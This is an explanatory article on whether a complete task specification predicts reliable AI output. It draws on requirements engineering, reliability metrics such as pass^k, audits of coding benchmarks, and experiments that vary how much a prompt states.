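# How well the completeness of a task specification predicts the reliability of AI output

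## What a complete specification and a reliable output are

A task specification is everything a person gives an AI system to describe what they want: the goal, the limits on how to reach it, the background facts, the material to work on and any examples. For a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, most of the specification is in the prompt, the written input. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, so its specification also includes the descriptions of those tools and the files it can open. The agent's harness is the software that runs it, supplies this material and passes on its actions.

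Guides to AI systems tell people to write complete specifications. Some users hope that a good enough specification will not only improve the output but also make checking it unnecessary. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes developers who already state what they want in ordinary language and accept the resulting code with little or no review. Whether this can be justified depends on how well the completeness of a specification predicts the reliability of the output. People use "complete", "reliable" and "predict" in more than one way.

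### One instruction and its gaps

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, "Delete the stale branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, where a team keeps its code and the history of changes to it. Programmers open a branch to build a feature, merge it into the main line when the feature works, and often forget to delete it.

"Stale" already has two established meanings here. *Viewing branches in your repository*, a help page of the code-hosting service GitHub, uses it for branches that have had no commit, or saved change, in the last three months. The manual of Git, the version-control program GitHub is built on, uses it for remote-tracking references, which are a local copy's records of the branches on a server. An agent that follows GitHub's meaning therefore deletes lines of work, while one that follows Git's removes local records and can, under some configurations,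 also remove local tags that nobody has sent to the server.

Choosing GitHub's meaning still leaves many details unspecified. The programmer may have several repositories on the machine, and each may exist both as a private copy and as a shared one. The programmer also hasn't said whether to keep a branch that isn't fully merged. Git's `-d` option deletes a branch only if it is fully merged, while `-D` deletes it regardless.

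Suppose the repository has forty branches, and twelve have been idle for three months. Nine of those hold finished features that have already been merged, and two hold a colleague's unmerged work. The last is a merged release branch that the company still uses to ship fixes to a customer. The programmer wants to delete only the nine finished feature branches, but deleting all twelve would also fit the instruction. So would deleting the ten merged branches, and Git's cautious delete option would allow this even though one of them is the release branch.

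Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a set of test tasks for agents that includes this chore. They score each task against two lists written in advance, one of the objects the agent should change and one of the objects that must stay untouched. The second list is easier to forget. People almost never write it out for a colleague, but van Lamsweerde points out in *Formal Specification* that some mathematical specification languages require the writer to add clauses saying that "nothing else changes".

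### The parts of a specification

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information in a task into goal, context and constraints. The goal covers the final state, the deliverables and the conditions for calling the work complete. In a request to delete stale branches, the goal is to have the idle branches removed, perhaps with a list of what was deleted. Context covers the entities, inputs and environment, which here include the repository, the shared copy and GitHub's definition of "stale". Constraints cover permitted actions, approval rules and whatever the agent must preserve, such as unmerged work and the release branch. The paper sorts information by its role, so a rule against touching release branches is a constraint whether it appears in the request or in a tool's description.

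A requirement is one condition that an acceptable output must meet, whether or not anybody stated it. Keeping the release branch is a requirement of the programmer's task even though the programmer never typed it.

### When a specification is complete

Let S be the set of outputs that satisfy the specification, and A the set of outputs the user would accept. For an agent, an output includes everything the agent did along the way, so a tidy final report does not rescue a run that deleted the release branch. The specification is complete when S lies inside A:

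S ⊆ A

Any output that satisfies a complete specification is acceptable. A task is underspecified when the writer has left out a requirement or a fact and some outputs that satisfy the specification are unacceptable.

The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a function that should return the largest number in a list. A weak specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, that admits the right answer, 5, but also 100. Adding the requirement that the result be in the list excludes 100. *SpecRL* measures completeness against the behaviour of an existing program, whereas A depends on what the user would accept. Lahiri also judges by what the user wants, requiring a complete specification to reject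 incorrect implementations and adding that only the user can say whether a specification is right. The labels can switch in the literature. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses "sound" to mean that every admitted behaviour is intended, and "complete" to mean that the specification admits every intended behaviour.

Completeness requires only that S lie inside A, so a complete specification can be needlessly strict. For example, "Delete these nine branches, in alphabetical order, one command each" rules out every bad result but also many good ones. No output satisfies a self-contradictory specification, so its S is empty. Because the empty set lies inside every A, such a specification counts as complete even though it is useless. A workable specification must therefore be satisfiable as well as complete.

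Completeness also depends on where the specification is used. "Delete every merged branch with no commit in three months" is complete for a repository that has no release branches but incomplete for the one above. Van Lamsweerde makes the related point that a specification is complete only with respect to a higher-level goal, which its stated properties must suffice to establish.

### Missing, ambiguous, contradictory or merely brief

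*Object-oriented requirements* (2019) restates Bertrand Meyer's 1985 list of ways a software specification can go wrong, the "seven sins of the specifier", which include silence, ambiguity, contradiction and noise. These faults affect S in different ways, and missing detail is only sometimes a fault.

| Condition | In the branch example | Effect on S | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | No word about the release branch | S includes outputs that delete it | Add the rule |
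| Ambiguity | "Stale" can mean idle or gone from the server | What belongs to S depends on the reading | Narrow the wording until one reading is left |
| Contradiction | "Delete every idle branch" and "keep the release branch", which is idle | S is empty | Drop one demand or rank the two |
| Harmless lack of detail | No order of deletion | S is larger, but the extra outputs all lie in A | None needed |

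Lahiri gives a short example of ambiguity. A programmer asked to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs twice. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) calls a rule with two readings a fork and a missing rule a gap. Its test is that a fork or gap deserves attention only if some actual run reaches the case and the possible readings lead to observably different behaviour. For example, if every branch in the repository has been idle for a year, a limit of three months and a limit of four give the same result.

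If the user would accept any of the results, nothing needs repair. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, describes a ladder of specification that runs from such "genuine indifference" to overspecification.

Length is therefore a poor guide to completeness. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe a prompt for a travel adviser that covers the task, the tone, the handling of unclear preferences and a ban on making bookings. It has nothing on visas or weather warnings. They define underspecification in prompts as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible, and by that measure this long prompt is underspecified. (The word has an older use in machine learning: D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*,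 apply it to a training process that can return many different models with equally good test scores.)

### From completeness to the chance of success

The sets S and A describe what is allowed and what is wanted. How often a model produces an acceptable output is a question of probability, and an elementary identity connects the two:

P(A) = P(S) × P(A | S) + P(not S) × P(A | not S)

P(A) is the chance that the output is acceptable, meaning that it does the task and meets every requirement, stated or not. P(S) is the chance that the output satisfies what the user stated. P(A | S) is the chance that an output is acceptable if it satisfies what the user stated. The equation's last term covers outputs that are acceptable even though they don't satisfy what the user stated. For example, a programmer asks for a log file of the deleted branches, and the agent prints the list on the screen instead,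 but the programmer doesn't mind.

As a hypothetical example, let P(S) be 0.9, P(A | S) be 0.8 and P(A | not S) be 0.1. The probability of success is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the programmer adds the missing rules, the specification becomes complete and P(A | S) rises to 1 by definition. If nothing else changes, the probability of success rises to 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. But the model now has a longer text and more rules to follow. If P(S) falls to 0.75, the probability of success is only 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 18. If P(S) falls below 0.70, the complete specification does worse than the incomplete one.

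Keeping P(S) at 0.9 is a strong assumption, because every added requirement makes S smaller. If the new text doesn't change the model's outputs, success stays at 0.73, but P(S) drops from 0.9 to 0.72 because the outputs that broke unstated rules now break stated ones. To reach 0.91, the model has to satisfy the longer list of requirements as often as it satisfied the shorter one.

Luck enters the identity through P(A | S). With the incomplete specification, a value of 0.8 means that the model filled the gaps correctly in four out of five of the outputs that did what the programmer said. Another model that is better at guessing what programmers usually want might reach 0.99 with the same specification. If the specification is complete, the value is 1 for every model, however well it guesses.

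Published "compliance" rates do not always measure P(S), which covers only the requirements the model was given. Huang and colleagues' *AM-BENCH* checks the same constraints in every condition, including those withheld from the agent. A low rate there may mean that the agent failed to follow constraints it was given or that it was never given them.

### Reliability

Reliability is how often a system succeeds and how consistently it does so across repeated runs and equivalent wordings. Repetition matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success across repeated executions, so it reports both the average success rate and the share of tasks that the agent solves every time.

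Two measures generalise that pair. The older, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where a good test can pick the right answer out of a batch. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. To estimate them, one runs a task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

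pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and then averages over tasks. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6, and pass@2 is 1, since any two runs include a success. At k = 1 both reduce to ordinary average success.

If the runs of a task are independent, pass^k is the single-run success rate raised to the power k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that real runs often deviate from this. At the example's success rate of 0.91, the probability of ten correct runs in a row would be about 0.39.

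The power rule applies to one task at a time, and an average over many tasks can hide very different behaviour. *AM-BENCH* compares an erratic agent, which succeeds once in three runs on every task, with a steady one, which succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Both agents have an average success rate of one third. The erratic agent has a pass@3 of 1 and a pass^3 of 0, while the steady agent scores one third on both. Someone who knows which tasks the steady agent can do can safely give it those, but there is no task that the erratic agent can safely be given.

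An agent can be consistent without being successful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 0 when p is one half and 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails. The paper treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness includes prompt sensitivity, which is how much results change when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Safety concerns how bad the failures are, which a success rate does not measure, since overlooking one idle branch and wiping out a colleague's work each count as one failure.

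### Three senses of "predict"

A person who claims that completeness predicts reliability may mean that stating more of a task's requirements, with everything else held fixed, raises the success rate on average. The claimed step from 0.73 to 0.91 is an example.

The claim may instead be that, across tasks, fuller specifications are correlated with better results. This can be false even if adding information to a specification always improves the output. If people write their fullest specifications for their hardest jobs, those jobs may well have the worst results.

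The most demanding claim is a forecast, from the input alone, of whether a single output will fail. Anyone deciding which outputs to check needs such a forecast. Rabanser and colleagues judge an agent's stated confidence by two standards that also apply to forecasts made from a specification. The first is calibration, which means that outputs given an 80 per cent chance of success do succeed 80 per cent of the time. The second is discrimination, which means that successes received higher scores than failures. Calibrated forecasts may not discriminate at all. If 91 per cent of outputs succeed, a forecaster who gives every output a 91 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify any of the nine in a hundred that fail.

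### The argument for leaving the output unchecked

Input-based assurance means relying on an output because somebody checked the specification and the process that came before it. The alternative is output checking, which means testing, reviewing or proving something about the result itself. Set out in full, the case for letting input-based assurance replace output checking has three premises:

1. The specification is complete, and the user can know this before the model runs.
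2. The model's output satisfies the specification.
3. It does so on every run and under any equivalent wording of the specification.

Therefore the output need not be checked.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 sets P(A | S) to 1 and premise 2 sets P(S) to 1, so P(A) is also 1. Premise 3 extends this result to every repetition, so pass^k is 1 for any k. The argument fails without the clause about knowing beforehand, because a specification that merely happens to be complete gives its writer no grounds for confidence. If Lahiri is right that only the user can judge a specification, then the programmer who forgot the release branch must also notice that it is missing.

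Few users would insist on certainty, and a weaker version of the argument requires only that the premises hold often enough for unchecked errors to be less of a burden than the checks. With a complete specification, the failure rate is at most 1 − P(S), or one in ten if P(S) is 0.9. A programmer might gladly accept that risk for branches that exist in several copies, but less readily for the two with a colleague's unmerged work, which may be the only copies.

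## Whether completeness can be established before the model runs

The argument for leaving outputs unchecked works only if the writer of the specification knows it is complete. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, because a programmer can correctly implement an incomplete specification and still produce the wrong program. Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of what a system must do before anyone builds it, have defined "complete" in several ways, some of which can be checked by reading the specification.

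### What requirements engineers mean by complete

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave separated three kinds of statement that people often run together. A requirement describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification describes how the machine must behave where it touches the world. Domain knowledge describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. In their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", the work is finished when the last two together entail the first:

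domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirements

The sign ⊢ means that the statements on its right can be proved from those on its left. Zave writes that the framework lets people determine exactly what successful completion means.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the case of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier, but it has no way to detect a visitor actually going in. A rule about entries therefore can't serve as its specification. Two facts about the turnstile bridge the distance: each entry needs a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the computer locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins, then

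entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the customer's requirement follows. The proof is only as good as the facts in it. If children can climb over the barrier, the computer may follow its specification perfectly while the zoo loses money. The customer also wants teachers to be able to pay for a whole class before anyone goes in, which no engineer could have worked out by studying the turnstile.

The same analysis fits the stale branches. Suppose the requirement is that no branch anybody still needs disappears, and the specification is "delete every merged branch with no commit in three months". The domain knowledge connecting them is that nobody needs a merged branch after three idle months. The one-step proof is valid, but the release branch makes the domain knowledge false. To notice this, a reader must know how the company ships fixes. Reviewers generally need this kind of knowledge. *Domain Knowledge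 in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that judging whether requirements are complete takes a thorough understanding of their constraints, limitations and risks.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that a specification should let the implementer build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. Few prompts come close to this standard. People who write "delete the stale branches" expect the agent to supply the missing knowledge, and it often does.

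The international requirements standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, also uses "complete" in a narrower sense. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) lists completeness among the standard's nine characteristics of a well-formed requirement. A single requirement is complete if it states all it needs to and a reader can understand it without further explanation. The paper's tool, which uses a language model to grade requirements, fails the line "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments" on completeness because it has no subject and no proper verb. A grammatical rewrite would fix this but still leave open whether a user can recover a deleted message. The tool forbids its model to add numbers or conditions that the original lacks. This is a sensible protection against invented requirements, but it also prevents the model from supplying a condition the writer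 forgot.

Completeness in the sense of S ⊆ A is a property of the whole set of requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018) has separate clauses for single requirements and for sets, and *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) lists completeness among the qualities of a set. An older standard, IEEE 830, also applied the word to the whole document. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) phrases its definition as a question for reviewers: does the document cover all significant requirements, the responses to all inputs, and all terms? A reviewer can go through the terms and inputs one at a time, but has no list of all significant requirements to go through.

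### Why a reader can find a gap but not rule one out

Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, distinguish internal from external completeness. A specification is internally complete if it answers the questions its own contents raise. External completeness concerns the application's basic needs, which can't be derived from one another. For example, an autopilot may or may not have to control the throttle, and you can't tell which from the rest of the specification. They write that without knowing the application's intent, there is no way to tell whether a specification is externally complete. They limit their method to internal completeness.

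The method treats each requirement as a trigger and a response. A specification is logically complete if its triggers, joined by "or", cover every possible case. If one rule covers input values above 5, a second must cover values of 5 or less, and a third must cover no input. Some checks go beyond logic. For example, software that must warn an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low should probably also report when the aircraft is back at a safe height.

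Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues developed these ideas into a set of criteria for finding errors (*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, 1991). By the time Leveson published *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), the original 26 criteria had grown to nearly 60. They require a specification to define, among other things, the behaviour for every possible input in every state, the response when no input arrives within a given time, and the full process of starting up and shutting down.

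A reviewer who applied such criteria to "delete every merged branch with no commit in three months" would ask what should happen to an idle branch that isn't merged, and what the agent should do if it can't read the date of the last commit or the server doesn't answer. The reviewer can find these gaps without running anything. But the release branch is merged and idle, so the rule already covers it. The specification passes the check, and the agent deletes the branch. Jaffe and Leveson warn that as few as two requirements can cover every case. For example, "If a branch is idle, delete it; otherwise keep it" covers every branch.

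One output that belongs to S but not to A is enough to show a gap. A colleague who remembers the release branch has found one. Proving that no gap remains requires showing that every member of S belongs to A, but nobody has written A down. Its contents may also vary from person to person. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of a development team that considers a specification incomplete without provisions for recording data, while the customer doesn't care about those provisions. The programmer and whoever ships the fixes may disagree about the branches in the same way.

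Leveson calls absolute completeness "probably unattainable" for most specifications, since the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. She aims instead for a sufficiently complete specification, which separates wanted from unwanted implementations in the respects that designers and customers care about. This is close to S ⊆ A, and the difficulty then lies in finding out what they care about.

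People are poor at noticing what a document omits. Leveson cites experiments in which people worked from diagrams of possible faults with parts removed. Novices and experts alike failed to use the missing information, though the experts could be expected to know it. In other studies, people given an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people given none, apparently because they trusted it to be comprehensive. These studies didn't test prompts, but if the effect carries over, a long and orderly prompt could make its author less likely to notice what it leaves out.

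A specification that was once complete may not stay complete. Jaffe and Leveson describe air traffic control software that was written for American centres and later installed in Britain. Its designers had not accounted for zero longitude, so the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. Use can also change what people need. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides, cites the software researcher Meir Lehman's observation that an installed system becomes part of its surroundings and so changes its own requirements. For example, programmers who learn that an agent clears idle branches every week may start making token commits to the ones they want to keep. The rule "no commit in three months" would then no longer pick out the same branches.

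### Why prompts make this harder

Traditional software projects have a stage for collecting requirements. According to Yang and colleagues, developers writing prompts usually start with a minimal version instead, expecting the model to fill gaps with common sense. They then look at some outputs and add an instruction for each fault they notice. With this method, they see only a small part of what the model can do.

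Conditional requirements easily fall outside that slice. A reminder about visas matters only for foreign trips, so a developer who tests a travel prompt only on domestic holidays won't see that the rule is missing. Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. Of these, 21 came from existing prompts, and the rest came from a language model that brainstormed requirements and analysed faulty outputs. Conditional requirements made up 40 per cent of the list (24 of 60), but only 14.3 per cent of those from existing prompts (3 of 21).

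Rare violations are just as hard to see, and some are serious. Suppose a travel prompt has no rule about dangerous activities, and one answer in a hundred suggests one. A developer who reads 20 answers has an 18 per cent chance of seeing such a suggestion, and would have to read about 300 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Other violations are frequent but hard to recognise. For example, Yang and colleagues describe a requirement that the suggested sights be close together, which a reader can't confirm without knowing the area or looking at a map.

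Whether S lies inside A doesn't depend on the model, but the results of trial and error do. Providers update models often, sometimes silently and without a clear record of what changed. If the current model mentions visas without being told to, its outputs give no sign that the prompt lacks the rule, and a new model that behaves differently may expose the gap. Developers also keep revising their prompts, and each revision can reopen questions that earlier trials had seemed to settle.

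### Audits of task descriptions assumed to be complete

The best-known audit of task descriptions examined SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark for coding agents. Each task consists of a real GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code it concerns. The agent's solution counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the project's own fix. The agent doesn't see these tests, so the design assumes that the issue contains enough information for a competent programmer to pass them.

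In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of these tasks, and published the results in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Three developers rated each task. They flagged 38.3 per cent of the issue texts as underspecified, and 61.1 per cent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid repairs. OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one developer was enough to flag a task, which biases the percentages upward. The company kept 500 tasks that passed and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

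A second audit found faults that human readers had missed when they screened the 500 tasks for such problems. OpenAI's reviewers re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests called a new function by a name that did not appear in the issue. The 138 were the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the percentage doesn't describe the whole set, but the 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16 per cent of it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the set to measure its leading models, partly because of the audit and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

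Some of these faults lie more in the test than in the description. If the user who asked for the repair didn't care what the function was called, the issue was complete for that user and the test was too strict. But if other code had to call the function by that name, the name was a requirement and the issue omitted it. The audit can't show which case applies, because the issue and the fix are the only record of what the original users wanted.

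For *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark from 2025, Scale AI tried to close such gaps in advance by having people add a list of requirements to each task, and the names of functions and classes that the tests use. These people could consult the tests and the finished fix as they wrote, but someone writing a prompt for new work has neither.

### The circularity

OpenAI knew where to look in its second audit because a model had already failed there. More generally, a user who suspects that an omission matters can best settle the question by running the model several times and comparing the results. If they differ in a way that the user cares about, the specification has a real gap. But input-based assurance was supposed to make checking outputs unnecessary, and this user has checked them to find out whether the specification is complete enough to rely on.

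Tyner Blain's *Complete Requirements* (2010), a post on a product management blog, holds that there is no absolute way to determine in advance whether software requirements are complete, and that market acceptance is the best measure. In Yang and colleagues' list, 41.7 per cent of the requirements, the largest share, came from analysing models' mistakes. That figure depends partly on how they assembled the list, so it isn't an estimate of how many requirements people in general can discover only from outputs.

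The reasoning is no longer circular when somebody can write A down independently. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, the two conditions given earlier completely define the right answer, and anyone can verify this without running a program. Most tasks people give language models have no such definition.

When a prompt is used many times, inspecting a sample of its outputs can save a great deal of checking. A company might inspect 300 outputs, correct the problems it finds and then run the prompt ten thousand times. But the 300 outputs are evidence about P(A), the chance of an acceptable output, for one model and one mix of inputs. They don't show that S lies inside A. If the company changed models, it would have to inspect a new sample, whereas a proof of completeness would still hold.

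### What checklists and structured questions can do

A user who can't be certain that a specification is complete can still find many gaps with little effort before the run. Leveson reports that engineers turned the completeness criteria into checklists and used them on radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station, and that medical device inspectors for the US Food and Drug Administration also used the criteria. Trials on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported their usefulness for detecting information that specifications commonly omit. However, engineers also told her that the criteria were hard to apply as a checklist.

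Language models can do part of this work. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o brainstormed requirements without seeing any outputs and supplied 14 of those on the final list, or 23.3 per cent. At least one of three human annotators had judged each of these important. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 found most of the faults that human raters found in written requirements, though it also flagged too many. In their own study, ten practitioners each ranked three versions of ten requirements without knowing the source. Of the 100 rankings, 74 put the tool's ChatGPT rewrite first, 25 its Gemini rewrite, and one the original. These rankings measure which wording the practitioners preferred and provide little evidence of whether anything was still missing.

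Few people seem to use such aids. None of those ten practitioners used a formal checklist, standard or tool for reviews, although nine had run into incomplete requirements. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47 per cent were unfamiliar with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148.

The text holds no clue to gaps like the release branch, so the useful questions are those put to the person. Answering "Which branches must survive, and who else uses this repository?" takes a minute and might well remind the person of the release branch. Good questions raise P(A | S) in the earlier identity, the chance that an output which follows the specification is also acceptable, but the programmer still doesn't know its value. Neither Leveson's reports from industry nor the practitioners' rankings include a count of the gaps that remained after the review.

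## How correctness changes as a prompt states more

A writer can find out how much each addition to a specification helps without knowing whether the specification is complete. Researchers measure this by lengthening or shortening the prompt while keeping the task, the model and the tests the same. Their experiments test whether stating more of a task's requirements raises the success rate on average.

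### From a bare signature to a full description

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) asked whether models do badly at specialised programming because they lack knowledge or because the prompts say too little. Their method, PartialOrderEval, turns each coding problem into 41 prompts by varying how much detail its description gives. The barest prompt contains only the function's signature (the line giving its name and inputs) and any supporting code. The fullest contains a long description of the function. The other 39 shorten that description: seven summarise it in 10 to 200 words, 16 keep a random selection of its paragraphs, and 16 leave out a block of consecutive sentences.

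They applied the method to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and to two sets of 60 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming. One ParEval set requires ordinary C++ code, and the other requires parallel code, which uses the OpenMP toolkit to divide the work among several processors. Eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families each wrote one answer per prompt, which was marked using hidden tests. The table gives the share of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the largest Qwen model in the study.

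| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| 200-word summary | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full description | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| The benchmark's original description | 0.866 | 0.667 |

On HumanEval, short descriptions bring most of the gain. The model scores 0.799 with a 50-word summary and does as well with 100 words as with the full description. On parallel code, it is still well below its best score at 200 words. The ordinary C++ problems fall in between, with scores of 0.867 at 75 words, 0.900 at 150 and 0.983 with the full description. Without any description, the model solves almost half of the parallel problems, presumably because function names such as "prefixSum" reveal the task.

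The drop on HumanEval from 0.921 to 0.860 is a difference of ten problems. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts add redundancy or overload the model. But each problem had only one summary of each length, and the model answered each summary only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

The random cuts show that content matters more than length. When the prompt kept 80 per cent of the full description's paragraphs, the model solved 74.7 per cent of the HumanEval problems, fewer than it solved with the 50-word summary. A random cut may remove a main point that a summary can mention briefly.

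### Requirements and hints

GPT-4.1 wrote the full descriptions with each problem's correct solution in front of it. Its instructions asked for a hint on how to implement the function, going through the solution step by step in full detail. Zi and colleagues then checked whether Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could solve the problems from these descriptions, and they edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 for ParEval that fell short. The scores of 0.983 and 0.967 are therefore partly a product of the design, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the model they went on to score. (On HumanEval the same check can't have held for every problem, since the model still failed 23 of them.)

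One of the parallel problems asks for a prefix sum, which is a list of running totals. ParEval's original description states this and gives an example, in which 1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2 becomes 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26. That is enough for a programmer to know which outputs are correct. The 25-word summary of the full description instead explains how to divide the input into chunks, add up each chunk and adjust the partial results. These instructions rule out almost no wrong answers that the original description allowed. In the earlier identity, they raise P(S), the chance that the output does what the user stated, and leave P(A | S) about the same.

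The gain of 0.30 over the original parallel prompts therefore combines the benefit of adding requirements with the benefit of stating the method, so it doesn't measure how incomplete those prompts were. A person who writes a prompt for new work often doesn't know the method.

Zi and colleagues also sorted the contents of the summaries by kind. Nearly all summaries state the goal, whatever their length. Longer ones more often describe the inputs and outputs, how to handle edge cases, and the implementation steps. These details all increase together, so the comparison can't show which of them raises the score.

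### Deleting one constraint

A cleaner test removes a single requirement and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. For example, one HumanEval problem requires a function that inserts a number between every two neighbouring elements of a list, and the altered version requires only that the function insert the number into the list. Such deletions lowered the success rate on HumanEval by an average of 11.8 points. The two strongest models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each lost 9.7 points.

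The same kind of deletion lowered scores by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A contest problem has a prose description, a list of constraints, rules for input and output, and worked samples, and these overlap, whereas a HumanEval problem usually states each detail once. A constraint deleted from one part of a contest problem may still follow from another, leaving the shorter prompt as complete as the original.

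The small average change on LiveCodeBench also combines gains and losses. On average, the deletions caused each model to fail 38.7 problems it had previously solved and solve 29.4 it had previously failed. In one of the newly solved problems, the task was to find the shortest route through a network of cities. The original prompt limited road lengths to a billion, and a note in the sample warned of numeric overflow. The model answered with a shortcut that works only when all roads meet in one city. After the limit was deleted, it used a general method and passed.

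Akli and colleagues explain such repairs by arguing that some wording leads models to memorised but unsuitable solutions. They based this explanation on reading the prompts and programs, and each model answered each version only once. Some of the changes may therefore have little to do with the missing constraint and could have followed any small edit.

### Requirements that models meet without being told

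Yang and colleagues tested whether AI output met individual requirements when the prompt stated them and when it didn't. They used 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A short program or a second language model then judged whether the output met each of the 20, including the ten the prompt left out. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6 per cent of them.

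Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 per cent on average and by 93.1 per cent in the worst case. In 41.1 per cent of cases, though, models still met the omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format and 22.9 per cent for conditional ones. For example, without being prompted, models often open with a summary but much less reliably warn a traveller of bad weather.

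The average pass rate for conditional requirements is, if anything, too high, because the judging model was instructed to count a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. For example, an answer about a domestic holiday automatically passes the rule on visas, so the pass rate among answers about foreign trips must be lower than the average.

Many of the instructions developers write seem to cover things models do by default. When requirements were left out of the prompt, the models still met 65.2 per cent of those taken from existing prompts, but only 21.5 per cent of those that came from analysing faulty outputs. Part of this difference comes from how the requirements were chosen, because those derived from faulty outputs are ones that some model had already failed.

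These defaults help explain why added detail stops helping. If a model already meets a requirement nearly every time, stating it can't raise the success rate by much. But the whole output can still fail often if it has many requirements. An output with 20 independent requirements, each met 98 per cent of the time, meets all of them only about 67 per cent of the time.

### What happens to unstated requirements when something else changes

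A model may meet an unstated requirement under one prompt and miss it under another. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which a model met an omitted requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 per cent across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The prompts differed in which other requirements they listed, so whether an answer about a trip mentions safety for solo travellers can depend on apparently unrelated instructions. When they excluded conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 per cent for stated requirements but stayed above 7 per cent for omitted ones.

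Model updates have a similar effect. The team compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B on the same prompts. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of the omitted requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. For example, when OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, outputs became 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim.

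Stating a requirement can therefore be worthwhile even if the current model meets it without being told, because an updated model might not. But Yang and colleagues also found that models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows.

### Results on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Yang and colleagues later repeated their experiments on two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and they report that the findings also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. On the two added tasks, models met 83.6 per cent of stated requirements and 59.5 per cent of omitted ones. They met an omitted requirement almost always in 25.1 per cent of cases, compared with 41.1 per cent in the earlier experiments, so the earlier rate does not hold generally.

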